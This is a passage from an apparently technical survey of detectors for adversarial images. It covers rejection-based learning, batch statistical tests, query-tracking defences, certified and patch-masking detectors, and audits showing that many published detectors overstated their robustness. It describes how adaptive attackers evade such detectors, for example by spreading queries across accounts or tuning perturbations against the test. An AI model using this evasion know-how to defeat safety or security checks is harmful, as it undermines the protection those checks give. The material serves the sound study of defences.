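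Their method works for labelling rules whose output always lies between two low-degree polynomials with a small average squared gap. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, require only that the average gap itself be small. Their algorithm first trains a classifier, then separately filters the inputs that the classifier assigns to each class.

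The weaker condition greatly reduces the running time for some rules, such as DNF formulas, which join groups of conditions with "or". For a formula of size s and uniformly random bits, the exponent in the running time falls from about √s to about (log s)². But photographs are neither normally distributed nor random bits, so these results do not give a detector for them.

### Adding a perturbation budget

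Rejectron's guarantee holds for any change to the inputs. In 2023, Palumbo and colleagues asked what a learner can gain when the attacker is limited to a perturbation budget ε. Their method is transductive, meaning it uses the unlabelled test images as well as the training data. It also rejects images near the decision boundary, following Tramèr's construction.

Suppose an attacker perturbs a clean test image x by at most ε to produce z. Let w be the image one third of the way from x to z, so w is within ε/3 of x and within 2ε/3 of z. The learner looks for a classifier h that labels the training images correctly and gives the same label to every image within ε/3 of w. The detector then rejects z if h's label changes anywhere within ε/3 of z.

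If the detector accepts z, its label is usually correct for the following reasons:

1. If h comes from a class with a low VC dimension and fits enough training data, it labels most clean test images correctly, so h(x) is usually right.
2. Since x is within ε/3 of w, h gives them the same label.
3. The balls of radius ε/3 around w and z touch, because their centres are at most 2ε/3 apart. The label is constant in each ball, so w and z have the same label.

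With n training and n test images, the share of errors is at most about (d log 2n + log(1/δ))/n, where d is the VC dimension of the class. The best comparable bound that Palumbo and colleagues list for a robust classifier without test images has 2^d in place of d. If d is 20, 2^d is about a million. For that d and an error target of 10%, about 2,600 training images are enough under the new bound, compared with hundreds of millions under the older one. Both figures are only amounts known to be enough, so a classifier without test images might need fewer than the older bound suggests.

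Rejection also increases the perturbation budget that the guarantee covers. If some classifier in the class makes no errors under perturbations up to r, transductive learning has a guarantee for budgets up to r/2 without rejection and up to 3r/2 with it.

The learner sees z but not x, so it doesn't know where w is. To get this larger guarantee, it must find a classifier whose label is constant around every possible w, which means everywhere within ε of z, and such a classifier may not exist.

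This can happen in the earlier example on the line, with clean images at 0 (class A) and 1 (class B), if both also appear in the training data. A classifier that switches at 0.5 withstands every budget below 0.5, so the combined method should handle budgets up to nearly 0.75. But an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can move the A image to 0.3 and the B image to 0.7. The label must then be constant from 0 to 0.6 and from 0.4 to 1. These ranges overlap, so 0 and 1 would need the same label, which contradicts the training data.

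A suitable classifier is guaranteed to exist only for budgets up to r/2, and transductive learning can handle those budgets without rejection. Above r/2, the theorem guarantees that any classifier the method finds will do well, but an attacker may be able to ensure that it finds none. The defender could then reject the whole batch, including its clean images.

### Results with neural networks

Rejectron has worked poorly with deep networks. Palumbo and colleagues tested its variant URejectron, which uses no training labels when deciding what to reject. Under an attack designed for URejectron, robust accuracy with detection was 72.1% on MNIST but only 14.5% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The CIFAR-10 result came from a setting that effectively turned rejection off, and other settings brought the accuracy close to zero.

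Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, identify several practical obstacles. Rejectron handles only two classes. It keeps new classifiers in agreement with the old one on the training data by copying each of the n training examples about n times, which means 2.5 billion examples per round for 50,000 training images. The most serious problem is overfitting, because a large network can often fit the training labels while changing its labels on many test images, including clean ones. Disagreement then no longer distinguishes the attacker's inputs from clean ones. The theoretical guarantee is also vacuous for a class this rich, since with a VC dimension of a million and 50,000 examples, the formula for ε gives a value far above 1.

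Ginsberg and colleagues replaced the copies with a small weight on each test image, chosen so that disagreeing on the entire test set counts for less than one correct training label. They then compared how often new networks learn to disagree on the test inputs and on fresh clean inputs. This test can detect harmful changes in the data from as few as ten inputs, but its result applies to the whole batch rather than to each input.

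Palumbo and colleagues also built a practical version of their own method. It trains a network to resist perturbations of both the training images and the unlabelled test images. It then uses a gradient search to look for a small change to each test image that would change the network's label, and rejects the image if it finds one. They attacked this version by repeatedly simulating the defender's training and adjusting the test images to fool the resulting networks.

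Under this attack, the system reached a robust accuracy with detection of 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The best classifier in the comparison reached 66.6%, but it could neither reject images nor use the test set, so the two figures come from different settings. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reported 73.7% for a classifier that also could do neither, up from a previous best of just over 70%.

Palumbo and colleagues also measured the contribution of each part of their system on CIFAR-10:

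| | With rejection | Without rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Test images used in training | 73.9% | 51.6% |
| Test images not used in training | 72.5% | 51.6% |

Rejection accounts for nearly all of the gain. Training on the test images adds at most 1.4 percentage points, and on MNIST with rejection it slightly reduced accuracy. The order of moves may matter more, because in this system the defender trains the final network with secret random choices after the attacker has submitted the images, so the attacker can't inspect it. A fixed network with rejection, which the attacker could inspect, reached 63.4%.

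### Tests for a whole batch

A simpler approach, called a two-sample test, checks only whether a batch of inputs comes from the same distribution as a set of known clean images. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) used a test based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the similarity of images within each set with the similarity between the sets.

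To decide whether a difference is large enough to matter, the tester pools the two sets, repeatedly divides the pool at random and recomputes the MMD each time. The test flags the batch if the original value exceeds 95% of the recomputed values. If the images are independent, this keeps the false alarm rate at about 5%, whatever the images look like.

Grosse and colleagues applied the test to handwritten digits (MNIST), Android malware and medical data. With 10 to 100 attacked inputs per batch, the test usually flagged every batch. But on MNIST it could not reliably detect an attack on decision trees that changed only about one pixel per image, even with 500 images. Carlini and Wagner later found that the test missed their stronger attack on CIFAR-10, even when it used all 10,000 images in the test set.

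Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, traced this failure to the test's measure of similarity, a fixed formula applied to raw pixels that captures little of a photograph's content. They instead compared features from the later layers of a trained classifier, where attacked and clean images differ much more, and tuned the formula to make the test more sensitive.

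Gao and colleagues also found that the shuffling test can raise too many false alarms. If an attacker makes several versions of the same photograph, the images in the batch are not independent, and the test can then report a difference between two sets from the same source more than 5% of the time. They corrected this with a resampling method that allows for dependence.

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) showed in *USAD* that this improved test still needs fairly large batches. On CIFAR-10 images attacked with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, it detected 83% of batches of 50 but only 29% of batches of 10. Their own test, USAD, measures how widely the features are spread and how much they vary when random noise is added to each image. It detected essentially all batches of 10.

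An adaptive attacker who also tried to minimise USAD's statistic reduced USAD's detection rate to 82% for batches of 10. For batches of 20, the rate was back above 99%. The spread of the features was easier to disguise, and the detection rate of a test that used only this measure fell from 100% to 19% for batches of 10.

These batches contained only attacked images. In practice, an attacker's images may arrive among many clean ones. Zhou and colleagues varied the mixture in batches of 50, using an attack that did not try to evade the test:

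| Share of the batch that is attacked | Flagged by USAD | Flagged by the test of Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 83% |
| 60% | 100% | 34% |
| 40% | 90% | 20% |
| 20% | 35% | 5% |
| 0% (false alarms) | 4% | 4% |

The decline occurs because, when a share a of the batch is attacked, the total variation distance between the mixture and the clean distribution is only a times what it would be if every image were attacked. In a test that averages over m images, the shift is proportional to a, while random variation in the average shrinks like 1/√m, so the batch size must grow roughly like 1/a² as a falls. Going from a 20% share to 1% would require a batch about 400 times as large. An attacker who needs only one success can keep the share low and also disguise the images.

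Zhou and colleagues point out that the test detects any relevant difference between distributions, including harmless ones. A batch of night photographs might trigger it if the clean reference images were all taken by day. They suggest using the test as a monitor that triggers other defences or human inspection.

### Detectors that track queries

A detector can catch some attacks from the images an attacker sends before the one meant to cause harm. An attacker with black-box access doesn't know the model's gradient but can estimate it by sending many slightly different versions of an image and comparing the outputs. Each query may look harmless and get the correct label, but the similarity among so many queries reveals the attack.

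Query-tracking detectors, also called stateful defences, store recent queries and compare each new one with them. If a new query is too similar to a stored one, the system can reject it or ban the account. These detectors target only attackers who need many queries. An attacker who has a copy of the model can prepare the perturbation privately and send one image, as can someone who attacks a similar model and relies on the image fooling both.

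*Blacklight* (2020) describes an early system by Chen, Carlini and Wagner that measured the similarity of images with a trained network. That system reset its memory after each detection and caught only a small proportion of an attack's queries, so a persistent attacker with many accounts could continue. Blacklight instead rounds the pixel values, computes a short digital fingerprint for each overlapping stretch of the image, and counts how many fingerprints two images share. Small changes often disappear in the rounding, so many fingerprints stay the same.

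*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) reports that Blacklight reduced the success rate of some leading attacks to 0%. However, *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) points out two weaknesses of comparing individual queries. Ordinary users sometimes send similar images, which causes false alarms, and an adaptive attacker can choose the direction and size of each change so that queries stay just far enough apart to avoid detection.

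Hooda and colleagues proved a limit on how well such a detector can balance these errors. The detector flags two images if their features are within a threshold τ of each other. The features must roughly preserve distance, meaning the distance between two images' features is always between K₁ and K₂ times the distance between the images. Let M be the average distance between two unrelated natural images, and let α be the probability that the detector flags such a pair.

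If τ is too large, the detector flags too many unrelated pairs. Keeping their share at α means that τ can be at most K₂M/(1 − α). The detector can catch a query that differs from an earlier one by random noise only if the length of that noise is at most τ/K₁. Therefore,

detection rate ≤ Pr[length of the noise ≤ (K₂/K₁) × M/(1 − α)].

A lower false alarm rate or larger noise reduces this upper limit, but the limit is often too high to rule out much. For a CIFAR-10 image, noise with standard deviation β in each number has a length of about 55β. Suppose unrelated images are on average 15 apart and the features preserve distance exactly. With α close to zero, the limit then falls below one half only if β exceeds about 0.27, which is more than a quarter of the full pixel range. For fainter noise, the theorem does not rule out nearly perfect detection.

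The false alarm rate in the theorem also applies to only one pair of images, while a real detector compares each query with every query it has stored. If it has stored a million queries and each comparison independently has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, it will flag about 63% of ordinary queries.

Experiments show a clearer trade-off than the theorem does. Hooda and colleagues tested Blacklight and a similar detector, PIHA, on images from two large collections. Raising the detection rate always increased false alarms, and larger noise made the trade-off worse. On ImageNet photographs, both detectors performed poorly once the standard deviation of the noise exceeded 0.01.

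Spreading queries out can also make the attack less effective. Noise that is too large gives a poor estimate of the gradient, because the model's behaviour far from an image is a poorer guide to its behaviour nearby. In the experiments, following these estimates increased the classifier's error less. An attacker can instead divide the queries among accounts if the detector tracks each account separately or relies on bans. Hooda and colleagues cite a related detector for model theft, under which attackers needed as many as 65 accounts to copy one model. Whether that requirement stops an attack depends on how hard it is to open an account.

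## Detectors with proven guarantees for bounded perturbations and patches

Batch tests and query tracking do little against an attacker who needs only one image. A certified detector evaluates each image separately. For each clean image it certifies, a proof guarantees that any perturbation within the budget leads to the correct label or a rejection. This guarantee holds even if the attacker knows how the detector works. Exact verification can supply such proofs, but it is slow. Most certified detectors use faster bounds, which are sound but can fail to certify an image even when the guarantee holds for it.

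### Bounding how far the outputs can move

A classifier network gives each class a score and outputs the class with the highest score. Interval bound propagation calculates how far an attacker can move these scores. Suppose the attacker can set one pixel value anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and another anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3. A neuron that computes twice the first value minus the second must then output a value between 0.5 and 1.1. The method calculates these ranges layer by layer until it has one for every score. This takes about as long as running the network twice.

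The ranges are often too wide because the method ignores how values depend on each other. If a later neuron subtracts the result above from itself, the output is always 0, but the method gives a range of −0.6 to 0.6.

Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably robust classification of adversarial examples with detection*, added a rejection class to the network and adapted interval bounds to it. Suppose the bounds for a picture of a cat, over every allowed perturbation, are:

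| Output | Lowest possible score | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| Cat (correct) | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Dog | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Reject | 2.5 | 3.0 |

Without the rejection class, these bounds would not certify the picture, because the cat score might fall below the dog score. But the rejection score always exceeds the dog score, so the network never outputs "dog". If it also labels the unperturbed picture "cat", the picture is certified.

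This check requires a clean image and its true label, so researchers run it on labelled test images. The share that passes is the certified accuracy with detection. It estimates what share of new images will be safe, but the defender can't tell from it which ones.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022) gives the network several rejection classes, since one may not capture every kind of attack. An extra layer could merge them into a single class, but each layer loosens the interval bounds. In an artificial example with 400 points, the bounds failed on 13 for a two-layer network with two rejection classes and on 21 for a three-layer network with one.

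Adding more rejection classes did not always help. On CIFAR-10, a small network did best with four, and with ten it did worse than with one, because several classes caught the same attacks. Baharlouei and colleagues therefore penalised the network during training for leaving any rejection class unused. Their method raised certified accuracy by more than 5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2 on MNIST, compared with a single rejection class.

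### A close match with the factor of two

Tramèr compared Sheikholeslami and colleagues' detector with a certified classifier that Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2020. His theorem suggests comparing the detector with a classifier at half the ℓ∞ budget:

| Detector's budget | Certified accuracy with detection | Classifier's budget | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 4/255 | 39% |
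| 16/255 | 32% | 8/255 | 33% |

Rejection therefore roughly doubled the perturbation budget at a similar accuracy. But Sheikholeslami and colleagues report errors on 55.6% of clean images for the detector trained for 8/255, and on 66.4% for the one trained for 16/255.

The certified classifier can also be turned into a detector without a slow search. The detector tries to prove that the label stays the same within 4/255 of each incoming image, and rejects the image if the proof fails. By Tramèr's midpoint argument, if the detector accepts a clean image with the correct label, no attack of up to 8/255 on that image can succeed. The 39% in the table includes only images for which the proof succeeds, so this detector would have a certified accuracy with detection of at least 39% at 8/255. That is slightly better than the purpose-built detector's result, but this detector would label only 39%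 of clean images correctly, compared with 44.4% for the purpose-built one.

*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) had already proposed using a certificate in this general way. Its method is guaranteed to detect every attack within the budget, though it may also flag clean images.

The match is only weak evidence that rejection can't help more in practice. It involves two systems on one dataset, and both rely on interval bounds, so they may share the same weaknesses. Certified accuracy is only a lower bound on a system's robustness. The theorem doesn't imply that practical systems will match, because the systems it constructs may be very slow.

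### Using the margin to detect attacks

Another way to bound the outputs is to limit how fast they can change with the input. A network has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by any distance moves its vector of scores by at most L times that distance. With ℓ2 distances, the difference between any two scores then changes by at most √2 × L times the distance the input moves. The margin is the gap between the highest score and the next highest.

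Suppose L is 1 and the budget is 0.5, so the attacker can change the difference between two scores by at most 0.71. Take two clean pictures of cats:

- In one picture, "cat" leads "dog" by 1.0. After any attack within the budget, "cat" still leads by at least 0.29, so the label can't change to "dog".
- In the other, "cat" leads by only 0.4. The attacker may be able to change the label, but "dog" can then lead by no more than 0.31.

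Every successful attack within the budget therefore produces an image with a margin of at most 0.71. A detector that rejects all such images catches all of these attacks without access to the original image. It also rejects the unaltered second picture.

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a detector based on this argument. They guarantee that it rejects every image that an attacker has perturbed by at most ε to change the classifier's label. This guarantee is stricter than robust risk with detection because it also covers attacks that start from clean images the detector would reject anyway.

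The guarantee covers only perturbations within the budget. In the example, a perturbation of size 0.6 could give a clean picture with a margin of 0.1 a wrong-label margin of 0.75, and the detector would accept it. Clean pictures that the detector accepts are safer because their margins exceed 0.71. To get a wrong label accepted, an attacker would have to shift the score difference by more than 1.41, which takes a perturbation larger than 1. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that perturbations beyond the budget can cause misses, but they don't report how often.

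They tested the certified version on SortNet, a network designed to have a Lipschitz constant of 1. It caught all successful attacks on CIFAR-10, as the proof requires, but rejected many clean images:

| ℓ2 budget | Clean images rejected by the new detector | Clean images rejected using SortNet's own certificates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5% | 22% |
| 0.3 | 31.5% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 58.5% | 86% |
| 1.0 | 95% | 100% |

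The improvement in the middle column is hard to explain. As the paper describes them, both methods reject an image when its margin is below √2 × L × ε, so they should reject the same images.

### Ordinary networks

The known Lipschitz bounds for ordinary networks are too large to be useful, so Zhang and colleagues estimate a local value instead. The simpler of their two detectors searches for a perturbation of the incoming image that reduces its margin, then calculates how fast the margin fell. In the published algorithm, most terms of the final test cancel, leaving only a check of whether the search found a different label within ε. The detector is therefore a version of Marro and Lombardi's Counter-Attack with a ten-step gradient search.

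On a standard CIFAR-10 network, this detector caught every successful attack in the main test. It rejected 15% of clean images at an ℓ2 budget of 0.05, 30% at 0.1 and 93% at 0.5. Training the network on perturbed images reduced the rejection rate at 0.5 to 30%, but the detector then caught 98.4% of attacks instead of all of them. For comparison, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 distance of up to 1.74 on these images.

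The results on ImageNet look better, but the perturbation budget was tiny. A perturbation of 0.1 spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image changes each value by less than a tenth of an 8-bit step. At this budget, the more elaborate detector, which also searches for a nearby point where the margin is as large as possible, caught all the test attacks on a vision transformer and rejected only 3.6% of clean images.

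Zhang and colleagues also report that 63% to 83% of the successful attacks on the standard CIFAR-10 network were "certified" for the simpler detector, meaning that the local estimate was large enough for the proof to apply to that attacked image. Checking this requires the clean original, which a defender doesn't have. The certification also doesn't cover other attacks on the same image, so it is much weaker than a guarantee for every perturbation within the budget.

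An adaptive attack that maximized the wrong label's margin cut the certified share at a budget of 0.1 from 76% to 9%. Repeating the search to get a higher local estimate raised the share to 98%. No attack got past either detector on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet up to 2.8% of attempts fooled both the classifier and the simpler detector. The attack did not directly target the detector's search, so a stronger one might succeed more often.

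### Patches

A patch attack, such as a sticker on a road sign, changes one region of an image by any amount and leaves the rest alone. A patch that covers 2% of a 224 by 224 image is about 32 pixels wide. Changing that patch from black to white moves the image an ℓ2 distance of about 55, so guarantees for small ℓ2 budgets don't cover such an attack.

Patch size is not a metric. In a 10 by 10 pixel image, changing a 2 by 2 square in one corner and then another in the opposite corner takes two patches of 4 pixels each, but the smallest single square covering both changes has 100 pixels.

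The proof that turns a detector into a classifier fails for patches. Given a patched image, the classifier searches for an image that the detector accepts and that differs from the input by one patch. The image it finds may differ from the clean original in two places, but the detector's guarantee covers only one patch.

The number of patches of a fixed size behaves like a distance, since applying one patch and then another changes an image by at most two patches. Tramèr's argument therefore works with this measure, and it turns a detector that withstands two patches into a slow classifier that withstands one. The argument halves the number of patches withstood, so it gives no robust classifier from a detector that withstands only one.

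### Detecting a patch by masking

A detector can catch a patch by covering parts of the image and checking whether the label changes. It uses a set of masks chosen so that every possible patch lies completely under at least one of them. For example, 36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels are enough for any 32 by 32 patch in a 224 by 224 image. The detector labels the image and its 36 masked copies, and rejects the image unless all 37 labels agree. *CrossCert* (2024) calls this agreement the consistency condition.

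A clean image is certified if the classifier labels it and all its masked copies correctly. Suppose an attacker adds a patch to a certified image of a stop sign, changing the classifier's label to "speed limit". One of the masks hides the whole patch, so the resulting copy is identical to the clean image under the same mask. The classifier labels this copy "stop sign", and the detector rejects the image because the two labels disagree. The proof works for any patch content and any classifier.

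The detector can fail when one mask hides something important in a clean image. If the classifier mislabels that masked copy, the detector rejects the clean image. An attacker might also be able to add a patch to the image that makes all the labels agree on the wrong answer.

Early detectors handled disagreement among masked predictions in different ways. *Minority Reports Defense* (2020) moves a mask across the image and declines to classify the image if the labels suggest an attack. *PatchGuard++* (2021) masks the network's internal features instead of pixels and ignores predictions with low confidence. This avoids some false alarms, but a clean image is then certified only if every masked prediction is correct and confident.

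HiCert, a detector presented in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025), rejects an image if any masked copy has a different label from the unmasked image or a confidence below a threshold. A clean image is certified if every masked copy either is labelled correctly or has low confidence. If an attacker then adds a patch that causes a wrong label, the copy that hides the patch still has the correct label or low confidence, and either one triggers a rejection.

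On ImageNet with a 2% patch, the previous best method left 9.1% of all images correctly labeled but uncertified. HiCert reduced this to 0.1%. However, each newly certified image has a masked copy with a different label, so HiCert rejects the image even when it is clean, and it still counts as an error in robust risk with detection. The certificate does guarantee that a patch can't turn such an image into one that HiCert accepts with the wrong label.

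### Repairing a patched image

A system can also use masks to recover the correct label. *PatchCleanser* (2021) first labels copies of the image, each with one mask in a different position. If the labels match, they must be correct for a certified image, because at least one mask hides the patch. If they differ, the system adds every possible second mask, one at a time, to each copy with a minority label.

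If the first mask hides the patch, a second mask shouldn't change the correct label. If the first mask misses the patch, one of the second masks will hide it and restore the correct label, which shows that the label under the first mask alone was wrong. The guarantee therefore requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. With 36 masks there are 630 pairs, and each pair can hide about 16% of the image, so this condition is harder to meet than the one for detection.

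A classifier that is correct under every pair of masks can also detect two patches, because some pair hides both. The same classifier can therefore repair one patch or detect two, so the factor of two appears again, this time in the number of patches. Repairing two patches requires correct labels under every set of four masks, and 36 masks give 58,905 such sets.

These certificates apply to images known to be clean. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) aims to certify incoming images that may already contain a patch. It proves that the usual test for repair can never certify an image whose label the patch has changed, even if the system repairs it correctly. The test requires all the labels to agree, and they can't because the copy that hides the patch has the original label.

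MRCert instead checks whether the incoming image looks clean or patched and applies a different test in each case:

1. It labels the image under every pair of masks. If all the labels match the image's own label, it returns that label.
2. Otherwise, it looks for one mask after which no two further masks change the label, and returns the label under that mask.
3. If it finds none, it makes a best attempt to repair two patches, but issues no certificate.

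In either of the first two cases, a certificate requires the label to stay the same when one more mask is applied. This ensures that no image one patch away has a different result. The guarantee assumes that the incoming image contains at most one patch and that the classifier labels the clean original correctly.

On ImageNet with patches 16 pixels wide, about 0.5% of the image, MRCert's certified accuracy on patched images was 35.1%. PatchCURE, the best earlier method in the comparison, certified none of them. The patches are much smaller than those in the HiCert test, but the task is harder because MRCert must recover the label and certify the result without access to the clean image.

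### The limits of continuous repair

A system could repair the image before classifying it, instead of recovering a label. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proved a limit on such repairs. The paper studied text prompts for language models, but the mathematics also applies to images with real-valued pixels.

Their theorem assumes that each input has a danger score that varies continuously, and that inputs below some threshold are safe. The space of inputs must be connected, meaning that it doesn't split into separate pieces, and it must contain inputs on both sides of the threshold. No repair can then have all three of these properties:

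- It is continuous, so a tiny change to the input never causes a jump in the repaired version.
- It leaves every safe input unchanged.
- Its result is always safe.

For example, suppose the inputs are the numbers from 0 to 1, each number is its own danger score, and numbers below 0.5 are safe. The repair must leave safe inputs such as 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. By continuity, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, even though 0.5 is not safe.

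The failure guaranteed by this proof may be harmless, because it occurs at an input exactly on the threshold. Bhatt and colleagues also proved that some inputs stay above the threshold after repair, but only if the danger score rises steeply enough compared with how much the repair can lower it. They tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo with 82 groups of prompts and a simulated repair. The theorem predicted that three groups would remain unsafe. All three did, as did 65 others.

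The theorem does not apply to a detector that can reject inputs, because such a detector is not continuous. On the line, it can pass every number below 0.5 unchanged and reject the rest. It then leaves every safe input alone and never passes an unsafe one, but its output jumps from an ordinary number to ⊥ at 0.5. The assumption that the inputs form a connected space still holds. Practical detectors usually also break the second property, that safe inputs pass unchanged, because they reject some clean images to be sure of catching attacks.

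Repairs can also avoid the theorem's limit by being discontinuous. For example, if only numbers below 0.5 are safe, a rule that replaces every other number with 0 is discontinuous, leaves safe inputs unchanged and always gives a safe result. PatchCleanser also switches abruptly between masks. The theorem therefore applies only to continuous repair, and doesn't show that rejecting inputs is better than repairing them in general.

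It doesn't strictly apply to 8-bit images either, because they are separate points rather than a connected space. For finite sets of inputs, Bhatt and colleagues proved instead that a repair with the other two properties must map at least two different inputs to the same result. This doesn't rule out good repairs for images, since a good repair should map many perturbed versions of a photograph back to the same picture.

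For images, the harder requirement is giving the repaired picture the correct label. An attacker may be able to turn two clean images of different classes into the same picture, as at 0.5 in the earlier example on a line. No repair method can then determine which one to restore, but a detector can still reject the picture.

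## What tests of published detectors have found

Most published detectors have no certificate. Their designers attack them and report how many attacks the detectors catch. The results depend on which attacks the designers try and on what the attacker knows.

### Ten detectors in 2017

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven recent papers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They had to rebuild seven of them because the designers had not released their code. They considered attackers with three levels of knowledge:

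- A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know about the detector and attacks only the classifier.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how the defender trained it, but doesn't have the detector or its exact training data.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector and all its parameters.

Carlini and Wagner measured the average ℓ2 distance an attacker had to move an image to make the classifier output a particular wrong label. On MNIST without a detector, the distance was 2.05. A good detector should increase it a lot.

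Several of the detectors use principal components, the directions in which a set of images varies, ordered from most to least variation. Another uses dropout, which switches off random parts of the network.

| What the detector uses | Zero-knowledge attacks | Perfect-knowledge attacks |
|---|---|---|
| An extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | Caught 98.5% on MNIST | MNIST distance rose to 2.26 |
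| A separate network trained on attacks | Caught 98% on MNIST | MNIST distance rose to 2.31 |
| A separate network that reads inner layers | Caught 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false positives | CIFAR-10 distance rose from 0.17 to 0.23 |
| Weight on the last principal components | Worked on MNIST but not CIFAR-10 | Failed |
| A classifier that sees only the first principal components | Not tested | Easier to fool than an ordinary image network |
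| Principal components of inner layers | Caught 62% on MNIST, with 37% false positives | Already failed |
| The MMD test on batches | Missed the attacks | Already failed |
| Number of similar training images nearby | Worked on MNIST but not CIFAR-10 | MNIST distance rose to 3.81 |
| Stability of the label under dropout | Caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | MNIST distance rose to 3.68 |
| Blurring the image | Undid 80% of weak attacks | No increase |

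Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers had believed, even against attackers who didn't know about them. The detector that uses the network's inner layers had caught 99% of the adversarial images made with two older, simpler attacks. Against a stronger attack, its detection rate fell to 81%, and it rejected more than a quarter of clean images.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected" (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten published detectors and defeated all of them with attacks that assumed full knowledge of the detector. The most resistant detector used dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network, and flagged images whose classification varied too much between runs. On CIFAR-10, evading it required changing images about five times as much as fooling the classifier alone, with an average L2 distance of 1.1, but people still couldn't see the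 changes.

Limited-knowledge attackers did almost as well. They trained their own copy of the detector on separate data, attacked the copy, and then used the resulting images against the real detector. This worked 98% of the time against the detector with an extra class, with changes only 4% larger than an attacker needed without a detector. It worked 90% of the time against dropout on MNIST, or 98% with changes 15% larger.

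### Marks that attackers could avoid

Carlini and Wagner found that some of the properties that were supposed to help detectors distinguish adversarial images from clean ones were artifacts of the dataset. On MNIST, adversarial images put more weight on the last principal components than clean images did. But those components mostly describe pixels at the border, which are almost always black in MNIST because the digits are centred. Ordinary attacks slightly brighten some of these pixels. An attacker can avoid detection by leaving those pixels unchanged, and CIFAR-10 images have no such border.

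Another detector was based on the assumption that an adversarial image's internal features would lie far from those of training images with the same label. But in 80% of cases on CIFAR-10, the adversarial image looked more typical of its new label than the original image did of its own.

Attackers can also evade detectors that check whether an image's label changes under dropout or blurring, by searching for an image that keeps its wrong label under those changes. Carlini and Wagner concluded that no known intrinsic property separates adversarial images from ordinary ones. Such a property may still exist, because images that fool an accurate classifier must differ statistically from clean images.

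### An audit of 14 detectors

Carlini and Wagner had to build attacks for individual detectors. Tramèr found a quicker check that needs only the published results. He proved that a detector that withstands perturbations of size up to ε can be turned into a slow classifier that is at least as accurate against perturbations up to ε/2. If that accuracy is far above any known classifier's, the designers have either made a breakthrough in classification or overestimated their detector.

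He compares this with a rule of thumb from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson for spotting mistaken mathematical breakthroughs. One warning sign is that the method would also prove something much stronger, which the paper never discusses.

Tramèr applied the check to 14 detectors. Where a paper gave separate error rates, he calculated its claimed robust accuracy with detection by subtracting the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the classifier's ordinary error from 100%. He had to leave out papers that reported only a single overall score, so the 14 are not a random sample.

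The published results for Miller and colleagues' 2019 detector, for example, imply at least 75% robust accuracy with detection on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 2.9. If so, then by the theorem a classifier with 75% robust accuracy would exist at a budget of 1.45. The best classifier Tramèr could find reached 30% at that budget.

Based on the error rates given earlier, Raghuram and colleagues' 2021 detector has a claimed robust accuracy of 100% − 5% − 19% − 20% = 56% at an ℓ2 budget of 4. That claim implies a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at a budget of 2, where the best known classifier reached 10%.

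Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than any then known. Tramèr's main explanation is that most designers tested only fixed attacks but concluded that their detector was robust to all attacks. Raghuram and colleagues used an adaptive attack, but Tramèr considers it too weak. Raghuram's group reported good results on MNIST at an ℓ2 budget of 8.9, much larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that budget can often turn one digit into a genuine picture of another, and no detector can prevent this.

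The other two detectors passed the check, but this doesn't show that they are robust. The audit can only identify results that look too good, so a modest result can pass and still be wrong.

### The audit and newer classifiers

The audit's comparison figures date from 2021 or earlier, and classifiers have improved since. *VanillaBench* gives the best results on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, as of July 2026:

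| Images | Budget | Best robust accuracy | Same model on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 0.5 | 87.3% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% |

These results contradict the range of 27% to 64% given earlier for CIFAR-10, which comes from a figure caption in the same paper. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

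The leaderboard uses only one budget for each list, but this is enough to recheck several of the detectors. A classifier's robust accuracy can only fall as the budget grows, so a classifier with 81% at 10/255 must have at least 81% at 8/255. Five of the 12 detectors still imply a classifier better than any on the leaderboard:

| Detector | Implied classifier | Best in the audit | Leaderboard in 2026 |
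|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 90% at ℓ2 0.85 | 66% | 87.3% at 0.5 |
| Lee and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 81% at ℓ∞ 10/255 | 59% | 75.3% at 8/255 |
| Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, CIFAR-10 | 80% at ℓ∞ 13/255 | 44% | 75.3% at 8/255 |
| Ma and Liu, CIFAR-10 | 96% at ℓ∞ 2/255 | 85% | At most 95.2%, even on clean images |
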